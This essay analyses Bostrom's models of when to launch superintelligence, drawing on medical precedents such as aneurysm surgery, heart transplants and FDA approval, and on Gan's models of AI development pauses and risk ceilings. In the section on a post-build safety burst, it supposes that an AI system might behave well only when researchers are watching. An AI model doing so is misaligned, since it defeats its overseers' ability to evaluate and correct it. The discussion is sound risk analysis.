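Keeping the annual death rate at 0.76 per cent forever would also be a mistake, because it would imply that people live another 132 years on average. A fairer test starts at 0.76 per cent and raises the rate by just under 4 per cent a year as today's population ages, which brings average remaining life back to 40 years.

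| Share of the risk removed each year | Wait at a constant 2.5% | Wait at a rate that rises with age |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 7.5 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 15 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 5.4 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 2.2 years |

All four waits get longer. At 10 per cent progress, the launch now comes when the risk is about 10 per cent rather than 19. The smooth curve only approximates real mortality, but using life tables instead wouldn't restore the original figures, because the error comes from how few people die in the next ten or twenty years.

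Wars, engineered plagues and other disasters would have to kill more than 140 million people in an average year to raise mortality from 0.76 per cent to 2.5 per cent. That is over twice the number of people who now die each year from all causes. Someone who expects deaths on that scale could defend the higher rate and would have a reason to hurry, but they would need to argue for that expectation separately.

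DaystarEld, a commenter on the LessWrong forum, raised a similar objection about medical progress, which the paper treats only briefly. The paper is meant to represent everyone now alive, but to DaystarEld its standpoint seemed closer to that of a "60+ year old with cancer and no family". The objection applies equally well to the death rate.

### Nobody has measured r

All these waits depend on the speed of safety work. Bostrom's tables run from "glacial" progress, at 0.1 per cent a year, to "ultra-fast", at 99 per cent. These values are scenarios, and he cites no measurement for any of them. He grants that some may be unrealistically extreme.

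It is hard to see how anyone could measure r. Observing it directly would require knowing the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe at two different dates, precisely enough to detect the change. Researchers can count the faults they fix or the tests a system passes, but converting those counts into a yearly percentage requires a theory of how such faults lead to catastrophe. That theory would be as uncertain as the estimate of r it was meant to provide.

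In the main example, at Bostrom's death rate, expecting too little safety progress is more than twice as bad as expecting too much. People who think progress is 1 per cent a year will launch today, with an expected 700 years. If progress was really 10 per cent, they could have had 910 by waiting, so they lose 210 years. People who expect 10 per cent when the true rate is 1 per cent will wait 9.4 years and have about 612 expected years instead of 700, a loss of 88. A lower death rate would widen the gap between the two losses.

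The shape of the curve is a guess as well. A fixed yearly percentage takes the risk as close to zero as anyone likes, given enough time. Charles Jones, in his baseline case for safety spending, assumed instead that half of the risk could never be removed. If 25 of the original 50 percentage points were permanent, and work removed 10 per cent of the rest each year, people should wait only 5.6 years and then launch at a risk of 39 per cent. That is a less comfortable kind of early launch, because it happens only when nothing more can be done about most of the danger. (Bostrom's later models let progress speed up and slow down by stage, but the rates are still assumptions.)

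More researchers and more money should also raise r, the rate at which the risk falls, though nobody knows by how much. If extra effort doubled r in the main example, so that each year removed 19 per cent of the remaining risk instead of 10, the best wait would drop from 9.4 years to 7.5. The risk at launch would drop from 19 per cent to 10, and expected life would rise from 910 years to about 1,050. Anyone who wants an early launch to save people who are dying now therefore has a strong reason to fund safety research.

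### If medicine improves anyway

So far we have assumed that the death rate before launch depends only on ageing and present-day medicine. New treatments could lower that rate even without the dangerous technology, and other dangers could raise it.

Bostrom expects that a sudden change around the time superintelligence becomes possible would more likely be for the worse. Systems just short of it might help people make new bioweapons or start a major war. They might also speed up medicine, but new treatments take years to pass clinical trials and reach billions of patients.

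His models don't apply that last point to the treatments that would follow a successful launch, but this inconsistency makes little difference to when to launch. If those treatments took 20 years to arrive, the risk at which to launch in the main example would fall only from 19 per cent to 18.

A medical breakthrough before the launch matters more, and it can affect the decision even before it arrives. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90 per cent within five years. They might then sensibly postpone a launch for 50 years. With five years at the present death rate and 45 at a tenth of it, about as many people would die during the delay as in nine and a half years at the present rate, and researchers would have 50 years for safety work.

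In the extreme case, medicine alone cuts the death rate to the 1 in 1,400 that a successful launch would bring. If life after a launch would be no better in other ways, launching gains nothing, so no launch risk is worth taking. If life would be twice as good, people still have reason to launch eventually, but less reason to hurry. With 3 per cent discounting and 10 per cent progress, the wait when the risk starts at 50 per cent grows from 6.7 years to about 14.

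Bostrom ran a version of this case in a more elaborate model, with the death rate falling sharply just as the technology becomes available. The best pauses get longer, but not dramatically, partly because he assumes that most of the safety gains come early in the pause, and partly because a 3 per cent discount rate outweighs such a small death rate. With a 1.5 per cent discount rate, the best pauses are longer, especially when the starting risk is very high. Doubling the death rate instead shortens them modestly.

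DaystarEld objects that none of this estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. Bostrom agrees that one could push the best launch date back considerably, but he covers the possibility in a few paragraphs and some sensitivity tables, while he gives safety progress eight scenarios and a separate model of testing. DaystarEld concludes that the tables in which launching as soon as possible comes out best assume almost no chance of long life by any other route.

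The objection is correct, and a small change to the simple model shows how much it matters. Suppose each year of waiting brings a chance s that medicine delivers the same 1,400 years without a launch. For the people waiting, that does the same job as safety work, because it gives them the long life without the gamble. In the formula, s is simply added to r:

p* = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r + s)

The table uses the 1-in-40 death rate with no discounting. The two right-hand columns again start from a launch risk of 50 per cent.

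| Chance of the breakthrough within 35 years | Cut-off if safety work achieves nothing | Wait at 1% progress | Wait at 10% progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 97% | none | 9.4 years |
| 10% | 87% | none | 9.6 years |
| 50% | 54% | 12 years | 10.7 years |

When safety work is going well, the prospect of better medicine barely changes the best launch date, since people would be waiting anyway. It matters most when safety work is slow and launching seems to be the only way to save lives, which is where the case for an immediate launch looked strongest. An even chance of a medical breakthrough within 35 years lowers the 97 per cent figure to 54 per cent. Whether an even chance is at all realistic depends on the biology of ageing, and the timing models don't estimate it.

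## What medicine shows about acting early and waiting

Bostrom's timing models depend on rates that nobody has measured for a technology like superintelligence. Doctors and drug regulators also choose between acting now and waiting, but they can usually count how many people die either way.

### Operating on small aneurysms

An abdominal aortic aneurysm is a bulge in the body's largest artery, where it runs through the belly. It usually causes no symptoms until it bursts, and then most patients die. Surgeons can replace the weak stretch of artery before it bursts, but the operation also kills some patients. *Immediate Repair Compared with Surveillance of Small Abdominal Aortic Aneurysms* (Lederle, Wilson and colleagues, 2002) estimates that ruptures kill about 9,000 Americans a year and that operations to prevent them kill 1,400 to 2,800.

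Surgeons had long agreed that large aneurysms needed repair. *A primer on infrarenal abdominal aortic aneurysms* cites results from half a century earlier for patients with aneurysms larger than 6 cm. After five years, 49 per cent of the patients who had surgery were alive, compared with 17 per cent of those whom doctors only observed.

Nobody knew whether early surgery helped patients with smaller aneurysms, so researchers in Britain and the United States each ran a trial. They randomly assigned patients to immediate surgery or to regular scans, with surgery later if the aneurysm grew beyond about 5.5 cm or began to cause symptoms.

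| | UK Small Aneurysm Trial | American ADAM trial |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,090, aged 60 to 76 | 1,136, aged 50 to 79 |
| Size of aneurysm | 4.0 to 5.5 cm | 4.0 to 5.4 cm |
| Operative deaths, early-surgery group | 5.5% | 2.7% |
| Average follow-up | 8 years | 4.9 years |
| Result | average survival 6.7 years with early surgery, 6.5 with scans | death 1.21 times as likely with early surgery |

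Chance could explain either difference in survival. *Small abdominal aortic aneurysms* gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.95 to 1.54 for the American ratio, so early surgery might have helped patients slightly or clearly harmed them.

The American figures show why the patients who waited did no worse. The American College of Cardiology's *Aneurysm Detection and Management Veterans Affairs Cooperative Study* (2010) reports 11 ruptures in the surveillance group, a rate of 0.6 per cent a year, and seven deaths from them. Lederle and colleagues reported that the operation killed 2.7 per cent of the early-surgery patients. At 0.6 per cent a year, the risk of rupture would take four and a half years to reach that level. Some patients of that age die of other causes before they need the operation.

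The patients who waited could still have surgery. A scan every six months showed which aneurysms were growing, and surgeons operated on those. Like Pindyck's factory owner, the patients gained from waiting because they learned something and could act on it.

In Bostrom's model, people wait because the launch gets safer. With an aneurysm, the operation stays about as dangerous, but waiting becomes more dangerous as the aneurysm grows. *A primer on infrarenal abdominal aortic aneurysms* reports that among 1,514 patients too ill for surgery, the yearly rupture rate was 3.5 per cent for aneurysms of 5.5 to 6.0 cm and 6.3 per cent for those over 7 cm. At the lower rate, waiting about nine months carries as much risk as an operation did in the American trial.

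The European and American societies for vascular surgery now recommend operating at 5.5 cm in men and 5.0 cm in women, according to *Ruptured AAA*. The trials included few women, so the evidence for the 5.0 cm threshold is weaker.

Even the limit for men is less certain than it looks. The trials compared immediate surgery with waiting until the aneurysm reached about 5.5 cm, and showed that waiting that long was safe. They didn't test whether waiting longer would have been dangerous. *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of the Incidence of Rupture, Repair, and Death*, which pools results for 25,040 patients, reports a rupture rate of 0.3 per cent for aneurysms below the limit and suggests that those slightly above it also rarely rupture.

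The British result looked different at eight years, when the death rate, adjusted for differences between the groups, was 17 per cent lower with early surgery. This difference was on the border of statistical significance. Zepf reports in *Tips from Other Journals* that the investigators suggested patients in the surgery group had been more successful at giving up smoking. By 12 years, early surgery had no survival advantage, according to *Preoperative Abdominal Aortic Aneurysm Diameter Is Associated with Long-Term Durability*.

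A Cochrane review, *Surgery for small asymptomatic abdominal aortic aneurysms*, combined these two trials with two others that tested a less invasive repair. Across 3,314 patients, those who waited did better at first, because early surgery killed some people within 30 days, but long-term survival didn't differ significantly. As in Bostrom's main example, the exact timing mattered much less than one might expect. But waiting was safe for patients who came back for their scans, and the American College of Cardiology warns that the result may not hold where patients are monitored less rigorously.

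### The rush to transplant hearts

A patient with a small aneurysm usually has years to decide, but someone with a failing heart may have only weeks. In December 1967 the South African surgeon Christiaan Barnard transplanted the heart of a road accident victim into Louis Washkansky, a 54-year-old with advanced heart failure. *Heart Transplant* records that Washkansky died on the eighteenth day, of pneumonia and acute rejection. Rejection is the immune system's attack on the new organ, and the drugs that suppress it also make infection more likely.

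Other surgeons didn't wait to see how he did. On 6 December, Adrian Kantrowitz operated on a 17-day-old baby in Brooklyn. Barnard did his second transplant on 2 January 1968, and Norman Shumway of Stanford did his first four days later. Shumway's team had some of the longest preparation but was not the first to operate on a person. He and his colleague Richard Lower had been practising on dogs for years, and *A Pioneer of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes their 1959 report of a dog that lived for eight days after a transplant.

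Barnard's second patient, a dentist named Philip Blaiberg, left hospital and lived for 19 months. According to *The first human heart transplant and further advances in cardiac transplantation*, his recovery did perhaps more than anything else to persuade people that the operation might have a future. Most other attempts around the world in those years failed early. The public followed Blaiberg's progress for months, which must have made the operation seem more successful than it was.

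Most hospitals soon stopped performing heart transplants. The historian of science Judith Swazey and the sociologist Renée Fox called this a *clinical moratorium*, a period when doctors largely stop using a new treatment on patients because too many of them are dying, but don't abandon it for good. *History of Heart Transplantation* calls the 1970s the "disenchantment period" and names just four centres that continued their programmes, in Cape Town, Stanford, Paris and Richmond, Virginia.

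During those years, the Stanford team learned to detect rejection earlier. One of its surgeons, Philip Caves, developed a way to take small samples of heart muscle from a living patient, so that doctors could look for rejection under a microscope. Doctors then introduced cyclosporine, a drug that suppresses rejection, for kidney transplants in 1978, and Stanford first used it for hearts in 1980.

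Surgeons also got access to better hearts. *Heart Donation and Preservation* explains that most early teams waited for the donor's heart to stop before removing it. In 1968 a Harvard committee proposed counting irreversible coma as death, and by 1981 American law had adopted the idea of brain death. Surgeons could then remove a heart that was still beating.

Heart-lung transplants followed a similar course. According to *Heart-lung transplantation*, three surgeons tried one each between 1968 and 1971, and no patient survived more than a few weeks. The Stanford surgeon Bruce Reitz and his colleagues then developed the operation in monkeys. They did their first human transplant in March 1981, using cyclosporine, and the patient did well.

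In hindsight, the moratorium probably cost few lives. As in Bostrom's timing rule, waiting is cheap while the gamble usually fails. A dying patient in 1970 might still have wanted the operation, since a poor chance was better than none. (Whether someone so ill could freely consent is a separate problem.)

It is harder to say how much the four remaining programmes contributed. Developing the biopsy technique required patients with transplanted hearts, so a complete halt would have delayed it. But cyclosporine reached heart surgery through kidney transplants, and Reitz's group learned much of what it needed from monkeys. The history supports continuing on a small scale, but we can't tell from it how long success would have taken if everyone had stopped.

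### Two ways to be wrong about a drug

Surgeons decide for one patient at a time, while a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides for everyone who might take a drug. The regulator can err by approving a drug that doesn't work or does harm, or by rejecting or delaying one that would have helped.

People notice deaths caused by a bad drug more easily than deaths caused by the lack of a good one. *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an opinion piece from the Foundation for Economic Education, a free-market group, argues that the victims of a bad drug are named in newspapers, while those who die for lack of a good one lie in an "invisible graveyard". It concludes that the FDA has an incentive to be too careful. That is plausible, but an incentive alone doesn't show how far the FDA's decisions are from the right ones.

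Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, tried to calculate the answer. By convention, a trial's designers set the bar so that a drug with no effect has at most a 2.5 per cent chance of passing. They use the same figure whether the disease is mild or deadly. Montazerhodjat and Lo instead chose the bar for each disease that would do the least total harm. Their rule amounts to approving a drug when

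(chance it works) × c2 > (chance it doesn't) × c1

Here c2 is the harm to a patient who goes without an effective drug, and c1 is the harm to one who takes a useless drug with side effects. They set c2 equal to the severity of the disease. To measure severity, they added the disease's yearly deaths to the years people live with disability because of it, weighted by how bad the disability is, and divided the total by the number of people who have the disease or died of it. A score of 1 would mean that every patient dies within the year. They set c1 to 0.07 throughout, based on American data on the adverse effects of medical treatment. They assumed that every drug had an even chance of working before its trial.

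| Disease | Severity (c2) | Best chance of passing a useless drug | Approve if the chance it works is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 9% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% | 13% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% | 21% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% | 41% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 58% |

Montazerhodjat and Lo don't report the last column, but it follows from the rule and the paper's costs. The version published four years later under the same title (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) gives ranges of 23.9 to 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer. The usual 2.5 per cent threshold is therefore far too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lax for prostate cancer.

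Severity also affects how long to keep testing. A larger trial gives a more reliable answer but delays a good drug for everyone waiting for it. The best trial for a pancreatic cancer drug has 1,027 patients in each group, and the best one for a prostate cancer drug has 2,414.

There is a strong case that people with a deadly, untreatable disease should accept weaker evidence that a drug works, but the model's exact thresholds are much less certain. The model sets c2 equal to the whole severity of the disease, which assumes that an effective drug removes all of the harm. Few cancer drugs come close to that. If a drug removed only a fifth of the harm from pancreatic cancer, the regulator should require a 33 per cent chance that it works, rather than 9 per cent. The model also uses the same c1 for every drug, which makes the threshold too low for the more toxic ones.

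The bar also affects which drugs companies choose to test. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) assumes that a late-stage trial costs $200 million. Suppose one trial decides approval, and a useless drug has a 2.5 per cent chance of passing. A company that knows its drug is useless would then profit on average from testing it only if approval were worth more than $8 billion. The paper suggests that the FDA could lower the bar for less lucrative drugs, because companies have less to gain from gambling on useless ones.

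The FDA has since issued draft guidance on Bayesian methods, which combine trial results with earlier evidence. *Why and how to do Bayes for clinical trials* (2026) comments on that guidance. A regulator can use these methods without setting a different approval standard for each disease.

### Approving first and confirming later

In serious cases, the FDA can grant a drug *accelerated approval*, which lets it onto the market early based on an indirect measure, such as a shrinking tumour, that is "reasonably likely to predict a clinical benefit". The company must then run further trials to confirm that patients benefit. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* lists some major successes, including pembrolizumab for advanced melanoma and a common form of lung cancer.

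Most of the early approvals have been confirmed, at least formally. The FDA gave accelerated approval to 166 uses of cancer drugs between 1992 and 2022. By August 2024, 102 of these (61 per cent) had full approval, 30 (18 per cent) had been withdrawn and 34 were still pending, according to *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*. The median time from accelerated to full approval was 3.1 years, which is a rough estimate of how much sooner patients got those drugs than if the FDA had waited for confirmation.

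But full approval doesn't always mean that a drug helps people live longer. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* covers 90 drug uses that received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020. The companies' later trials had satisfied the FDA for 51 of them, but only 27 of the 90 had evidence of longer survival. Another 30 had no such evidence, and for the other 33 the effect on survival was unknown. A drug that doesn't lengthen life can still be worth taking if it relieves symptoms.

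The confirming trials often rely on indirect measures too. *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* found that for 23 of the 38 drugs it sampled, every confirming trial relied on such measures. These trials can confirm that a tumour shrinks or stops growing for a time without showing whether the patient lives longer or feels better.

We should expect some failures from a programme that accepts weaker evidence in return for speed. If the FDA never had to withdraw a drug, it would probably be waiting too long. The 18 per cent and 61 per cent figures don't show whether the programme is reckless or worthwhile, because they don't measure how much life the good drugs added in those extra years or how much harm the bad ones did.

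### A vaccine for an epidemic that never came

In early 1976, a new flu virus similar to one that infects pigs spread among soldiers at an army base in New Jersey. The US government feared a pandemic and set out to vaccinate the whole country before the virus could spread further. By December, more than 40 million people had received the vaccine. There was still no sign of the virus spreading beyond the base, but doctors were reporting cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome among vaccinated people.

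In Guillain-Barré syndrome, the immune system attacks the nerves, which can cause paralysis. *Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination* cites a relative risk of 7.6 for the 1976 vaccine, or about ten extra cases per million people vaccinated. It adds that between 3 and 10 per cent of patients die and a fifth still can't walk after six months. Over 45 million people were vaccinated, according to *Vaccine Hesitancy*. These figures imply about 450 extra cases, perhaps 14 to 45 deaths, and some 90 people who still couldn't walk after six months.

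No ordinary trial could have found this danger in advance. At ten extra cases per million, a trial that vaccinated 10,000 people would have had about a one-in-ten chance of producing even one. Doctors could see the problem only because tens of millions of people had already received the injection.

Two officials who ran the programme defended it 30 years later in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*. They argue that if the virus had been spreading, the benefits of the vaccine would have far outweighed the small risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome. A simple calculation supports them. Suppose a pandemic would have killed one in 10,000 of the people vaccinated, or 4,500, and the vaccine would have saved them all. Even with 45 deaths from the vaccine, the campaign would have saved lives on average if the chance of a pandemic was above 1 per cent.

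That calculation compares vaccinating early with never vaccinating, but the government could also have made the vaccine and stored it until the virus appeared somewhere else. If the virus never did, nobody would have had the injection. But flu can spread quickly, and the campaign took more than two months to reach 40 million people. Storing the vaccine would have relied on officials spotting an outbreak and vaccinating people faster than it spread. So the defence shows at most that the vaccine was worth having, not that people should have received it before a second outbreak.

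The government suspended the campaign in December. During the 2009 flu pandemic, health authorities watched for Guillain-Barré syndrome from the start. A study in seven European countries, *Guillain-Barré Syndrome and Adjuvanted Pandemic Influenza A (H1N1) 2009 Vaccines*, estimated that the vaccines made the syndrome 1.9 times as likely in the six weeks after an injection, with a confidence interval of 1.1 to 3.2. Most estimates for flu vaccines since 1976 are consistent with no added risk, according to *Interpretation of vaccine associated neurological adverse events*.

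### What made these choices manageable

All these treatments were given to many separate people, and one patient's death didn't endanger the others. Doctors could therefore treat some patients, leave others alone and compare the results. The comparison took far more cases than any one doctor sees. If an operation kills 2.7 per cent of patients, a surgeon has about a one-in-four chance of doing 50 in a row without a death. A surgeon who did so could easily come to believe that the operation is safe.

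The comparisons gave people measured death rates to argue about. Someone who disagreed with the 5.5 cm limit could propose another trial. But the rates had wide margins of error, and researchers had to keep counting deaths for years after a treatment was in use.

The losses were also bounded. A policy that caused deaths could still be reversed, and the treatments could harm only the people who received them. A catastrophe that reaches everyone at once has neither limit, so it would be a mistake to apply medicine's thresholds to it directly.

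Doctors and officials also had the power to stop, though some were slow to use it. The 1976 campaign ended within weeks of the first reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome. Cancer drugs whose early approval turned out to be a mistake have stayed in use much longer. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* covers 23 American approvals that were based on trials without a comparison group and later withdrawn. Withdrawal took five years on average and just over ten at the longest. Of another 67 drugs still awaiting confirmation in the United States, 18 had already missed the deadline for their confirming trials.

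## Learning before launch: late pauses, tests and gradual release

With a technology that might kill everyone at once, people can't make the comparisons that doctors make between patients. They have to learn what they can before launch, or during it if they can release the technology in small steps.

### A study before the treatment

Suppose now that the chemists on the island can't make their treatment safer, but that a one-year study would show for certain whether it works or kills. As before, the 1,000 islanders have 20 years left on average, or 60 if the treatment works, and there is a 30 per cent chance that it kills everyone.

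About 50 people die during the study, and the islanders live a total of roughly 975 years while they wait. The study has a 70 per cent chance of clearing the treatment. If it does, the 950 survivors take it and live a total of 57,000 more years. Otherwise they pour it away and live a total of 19,000.

| Plan | Expected years of life |
|---|---|
| Never treat | 20,000 |
| Treat today | 42,000 |
| Wait a year, then treat whatever the study finds | 40,875 |
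| Wait a year, then treat only if the study clears the treatment | 46,575 |

Treating everyone today is more than twice as good as never treating anyone, but it is still a mistake, because waiting for the study gives 4,575 more years. Arrow and Fisher, as well as Henry, argued in 1974 that an irreversible step has to be better than the best plan that begins with waiting, not just better than doing nothing.

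The delay alone loses 1,125 years, which is why the third plan is worse than treating today. The option to refuse a bad treatment adds 5,700 years. As with Pindyck's factory, that gain exists only because new information can change the decision.

A study that never gives a false alarm about a good treatment is worth the year's delay if it detects a bad one at least one time in five. But even a perfect study isn't worth the wait if it takes longer than about five years, because too many islanders would die before it finished.

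### Studying the finished system

The timing models described earlier assume that safety work removes the same share of the risk every year. In a later model, Bostrom lets that share change. Phase 1 lasts until the dangerous system exists and somebody could launch it. Until then, researchers have only theories and weaker predecessors to work with, and they don't know which design will matter, so he expects moderate progress on safety.

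Phase 2 is a deliberate pause between building the system and launching it. Researchers can now run the actual system under restrictions, look for ways it fails, modify it, and use its abilities to speed up their work. Bostrom calls the resulting rapid progress a "safety windfall". Progress slows as researchers use up the easiest ideas, so he divides the pause into four stages.

He tries eight scenarios with different rates. The right-hand column below gives a simpler set of rates, made up for illustration.

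| Stage of the pause | What Bostrom expects | Share of the risk removed, for illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 2a | very rapid progress for weeks or months | 90% a year, for three months |
| 2b | fast progress for about a year | 50%, for one year |
| 2c | about the Phase 1 rate, for several years | 10% a year |
| 2d | very slow progress, without end | 1% a year |

The stopping rule from the simple timing model still applies. People should keep waiting as long as the work lowers the risk by more than the deaths cost. With a death rate of 1 in 40 and no discounting, the made-up rates give these pauses:

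| Launch risk when the system first exists | Best pause | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 1% |
| 5% | 3 months | 3% |
| 20% | 15 months | 6% |
| 50% | 15 months | 14% |
| 80% | 3 years | 19% |
| 99% | 5 years | 19% |

If a starting risk of 50 per cent falls by a steady 10 per cent a year, it is best to wait 9.4 years and launch when the risk is 19 per cent. With the burst, it is best to wait only 15 months, and the risk at launch is lower. Many of the best pauses end when a fast stage does, because the risk then falls too slowly to justify the deaths from waiting longer. Bostrom's tables, which also include discounting and risk aversion, show a similar pattern of pauses lasting months or a few years.

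The same assumption is a reason to hurry through Phase 1. As many people die in a year of Phase 1 as in a year of the pause, but the year in Phase 1 reduces the risk less. In the 50 per cent example, getting the system a year sooner prevents deaths equal in harm to about 2 percentage points of launch risk. If Phase 1 work removes 10 per cent of the risk a year, losing a year of it adds about 1.5 points, so hurrying is slightly better. At 15 per cent a year, hurrying would do more harm than good.

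Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly until they have the system and then be ready to pause before launching it. He concentrates on the pause partly because company leaders or governments may be able to choose how long it lasts, whereas technical difficulty and competitive investment largely determine when the system arrives.

### How much depends on the burst

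Bostrom gives sensible reasons to expect a burst of safety progress, but no measurements of one. The history of heart transplants partly supports his argument, because only some of the progress depended on doing the real operation.

An AI system could also be harder to study than a transplanted heart. If it can tell when researchers are watching, it may behave well only then. Researchers who want its help with safety work would have to rely on it before they knew it was safe.

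Without the burst, the best pause in the example returns from 15 months to 9.4 years. The best pause also depends on the death rate, which Bostrom sets at more than three times today's figure. If deaths instead start at 0.76 per cent a year and rise as the population ages, the best pause grows from 15 months to nearly seven years, and the risk at launch is about 8 per cent.

There is then no reason to hurry through Phase 1 either. A seven-year pause runs well into stage 2c, where safety work moves only as fast as it did before the system existed. Finishing Phase 1 a year sooner and pausing a year longer would therefore leave the launch date and the risk unchanged.

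If future years are discounted at 3 per cent a year and life after a launch is assumed to be twice as good, the pause returns to 15 months, even with the more realistic death rates. The case for a *brief* pause therefore depends on discounting as well as on the burst. Someone who cares equally about every future year should be willing to hold the finished system back for much longer.

### When a twelve-month pause helps

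In Bostrom's model, the catastrophe can happen only at launch, so it is safe to hold back the finished system and study it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) instead assumes that operating a powerful AI system carries some danger every month, and that each increase in capability adds more. It covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly all mental work, which lasts 18 months at full speed.

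The risk figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The group put the chance of losing control of AI at 75 per cent at full speed, and at about 40 per cent under a stricter regime with outside assessors and a government cap on each company's risk. Gan treats the stricter regime as a twelve-month pause at the start, then calculates how productive safety research would have to be to lower the risk that much.

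Both percentages are therefore inputs to the model. The fall from 75 to 40 per cent is not evidence that a pause works, because Gan chose the productivity of research to produce that result. The chosen productivity is also high, since a month of safety research removes 8.3 per cent of all later danger, or about 64 per cent in a year.

Gan adds up the monthly danger into a total, H, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A 75 per cent chance corresponds to an H of 1.39. If development picks up after a pause exactly where it left off, one month of pausing lowers H by about

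m × A − w

where m is the share of later danger that a month of research removes, A is the danger still to come, and w is the danger of keeping the present model running for that month. At the start, this is 0.086 × 1.39 − 0.002, or 0.117.

An early pause works well because the current model is still weak and nearly all the danger lies ahead. Later, the model is stronger and less of the danger remains. Three quarters of the danger comes in roughly the last three months. At the usual level of safety spending, a pause that begins after month 16 does more harm than good.

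Gan then compares starting dates for a twelve-month pause in which the computing power freed from capability research goes to safety work. The comparison accounts for two possible reasons to start late: stronger models might make safety research more productive, and findings from earlier models might not apply to them.

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start | Fall in risk, best start | Fall in risk, immediate start |
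|---|---|---|---|---|
| same as at the start | all | 0 | 60 points | 60 points |
| three times as high | all | 0 | 60 points | 60 points |
| same as at the start | half | 2.1 | 44 points | 44 points |
| three times as high | half | 9.2 | 48 points | 45 points |

Delaying the pause helps noticeably only when both reasons apply. Even then, the best time to start it is halfway through the 18 months, which gains only three points over pausing at once.

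This is hard to reconcile with "slow to berth", though it doesn't test it directly. Gan's safety research improves gradually and at most triples, whereas Bostrom imagines a jump when the finished system arrives. The deeper disagreement is about whether a finished system is dangerous while still in the laboratory. A late pause makes sense if people can lock the system up and study it safely, but if it is already dangerous there, they need to pause before building it.

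The benefit depends heavily on how productive the research is. At the assumed productivity, an immediate pause reduces the risk from 75 to 15 per cent. Putting lower values into Gan's formula, while keeping the full-speed risk at 75 per cent, gives a risk of 37 per cent if research is half as productive and 67 per cent if it is a tenth as productive. If research achieves nothing, the pause slightly raises the risk, because people spend an extra year exposed to the first model.

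That last case changes if computing power keeps growing during the pause, because the laboratory then moves faster afterwards and spends less time at the most dangerous levels. In the scenario, an early pause then lowers the risk by nearly five points even if nobody learns anything. This holds only if the danger of each advance grows no more than in proportion to its speed. If a sudden rush is especially dangerous, catching up could cancel the gain.

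A regulator might want to guarantee both that the monthly danger stays below a ceiling and that no advance comes more than a year late, in case a rival overtakes. Gan sets the ceiling at about 5 per cent a month for three companies together. No policy can guarantee both if safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as assumed.

One policy does keep them as long as productivity is at least 69 per cent. The laboratory first spends a year using all its computing power for safety research, then follows its original development path. Computing power has quadrupled by then, so development takes only an eighth of it instead of half, and safety research gets the rest. At 69 per cent productivity, the remaining risk of catastrophe is 8 per cent, but customers get no AI services until development is complete, two and a half years after the start.

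Safety research can also be expanded without a pause by giving it more computing power. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses the same risk judgements to compare ways of supplying that power. Taking it from customers, mostly early on, lowers the risk from 75 to 51 per cent without delaying any advance. If the risk at full speed is 25 per cent, it falls to 14 per cent. At the paper's main budget for lost services, the tested rules that also slowed capability research reduced the risk by at most one percentage point more.

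Slowing down also gives knowledge more time to build up before the dangerous levels arrive, but it exposes people to each level for longer. Gan finds that the harm from longer exposure outweighs the benefit of added knowledge once safety research is less than about a sixth as productive as assumed. Nobody has measured that productivity, so a regulator can't learn from the papers how much a pause would lower the risk.

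### Tests that pass or fail

In Bostrom's phase model, the decision maker knows the launch risk at every moment. In practice, people would have to estimate it from tests, so Bostrom adds a version in which the risk is unknown. When the system first exists, its launch risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent.

Safety work then lowers the risk in the same stages as before, and researchers test the system each time another fifth of the remaining risk has been removed. The system's chance of failing a test equals its true risk at that moment, so a system with a 40 per cent risk has a 40 per cent chance of failing.

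After each test result, the decision maker uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each risk level, multiplying it by the chance that a system at that level would produce the result, then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 100 per cent. Before the first test, the seven levels are equally likely, at about 14 per cent each. Safety work has removed a fifth of the risk by the time of that test.

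| Risk at the start | Risk when tested | Probability after a pass | Probability after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 24% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 4% | 23% | 1% |
| 20% | 16% | 20% | 6% |
| 50% | 40% | 14% | 14% |
| 80% | 64% | 9% | 23% |
| 95% | 76% | 6% | 27% |
| 99% | 79% | 5% | 28% |

For the 20 per cent row, 1/7 × 0.84 divided by the overall chance of a pass (0.6) gives 20 per cent. The average risk is 40 per cent just before the test, then falls to 24 per cent after a pass or rises to 64 per cent after a fail.

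To see what that information is worth, suppose safety work stops there and a successful launch would raise average remaining life from 40 years to only 60. The cut-off for launching is then a risk of 33 per cent. Without a test, the average risk of 40 per cent is too high, so people don't launch and live 40 more years on average. With the test, they launch only after a pass, which raises the average to about 43 years. If success would instead raise the average to 1,400 years, the cut-off is 97 per cent, and the risk is well below that even after a failed test. The test then can't change the choice between launching and never launching, though it can still change how long people wait.

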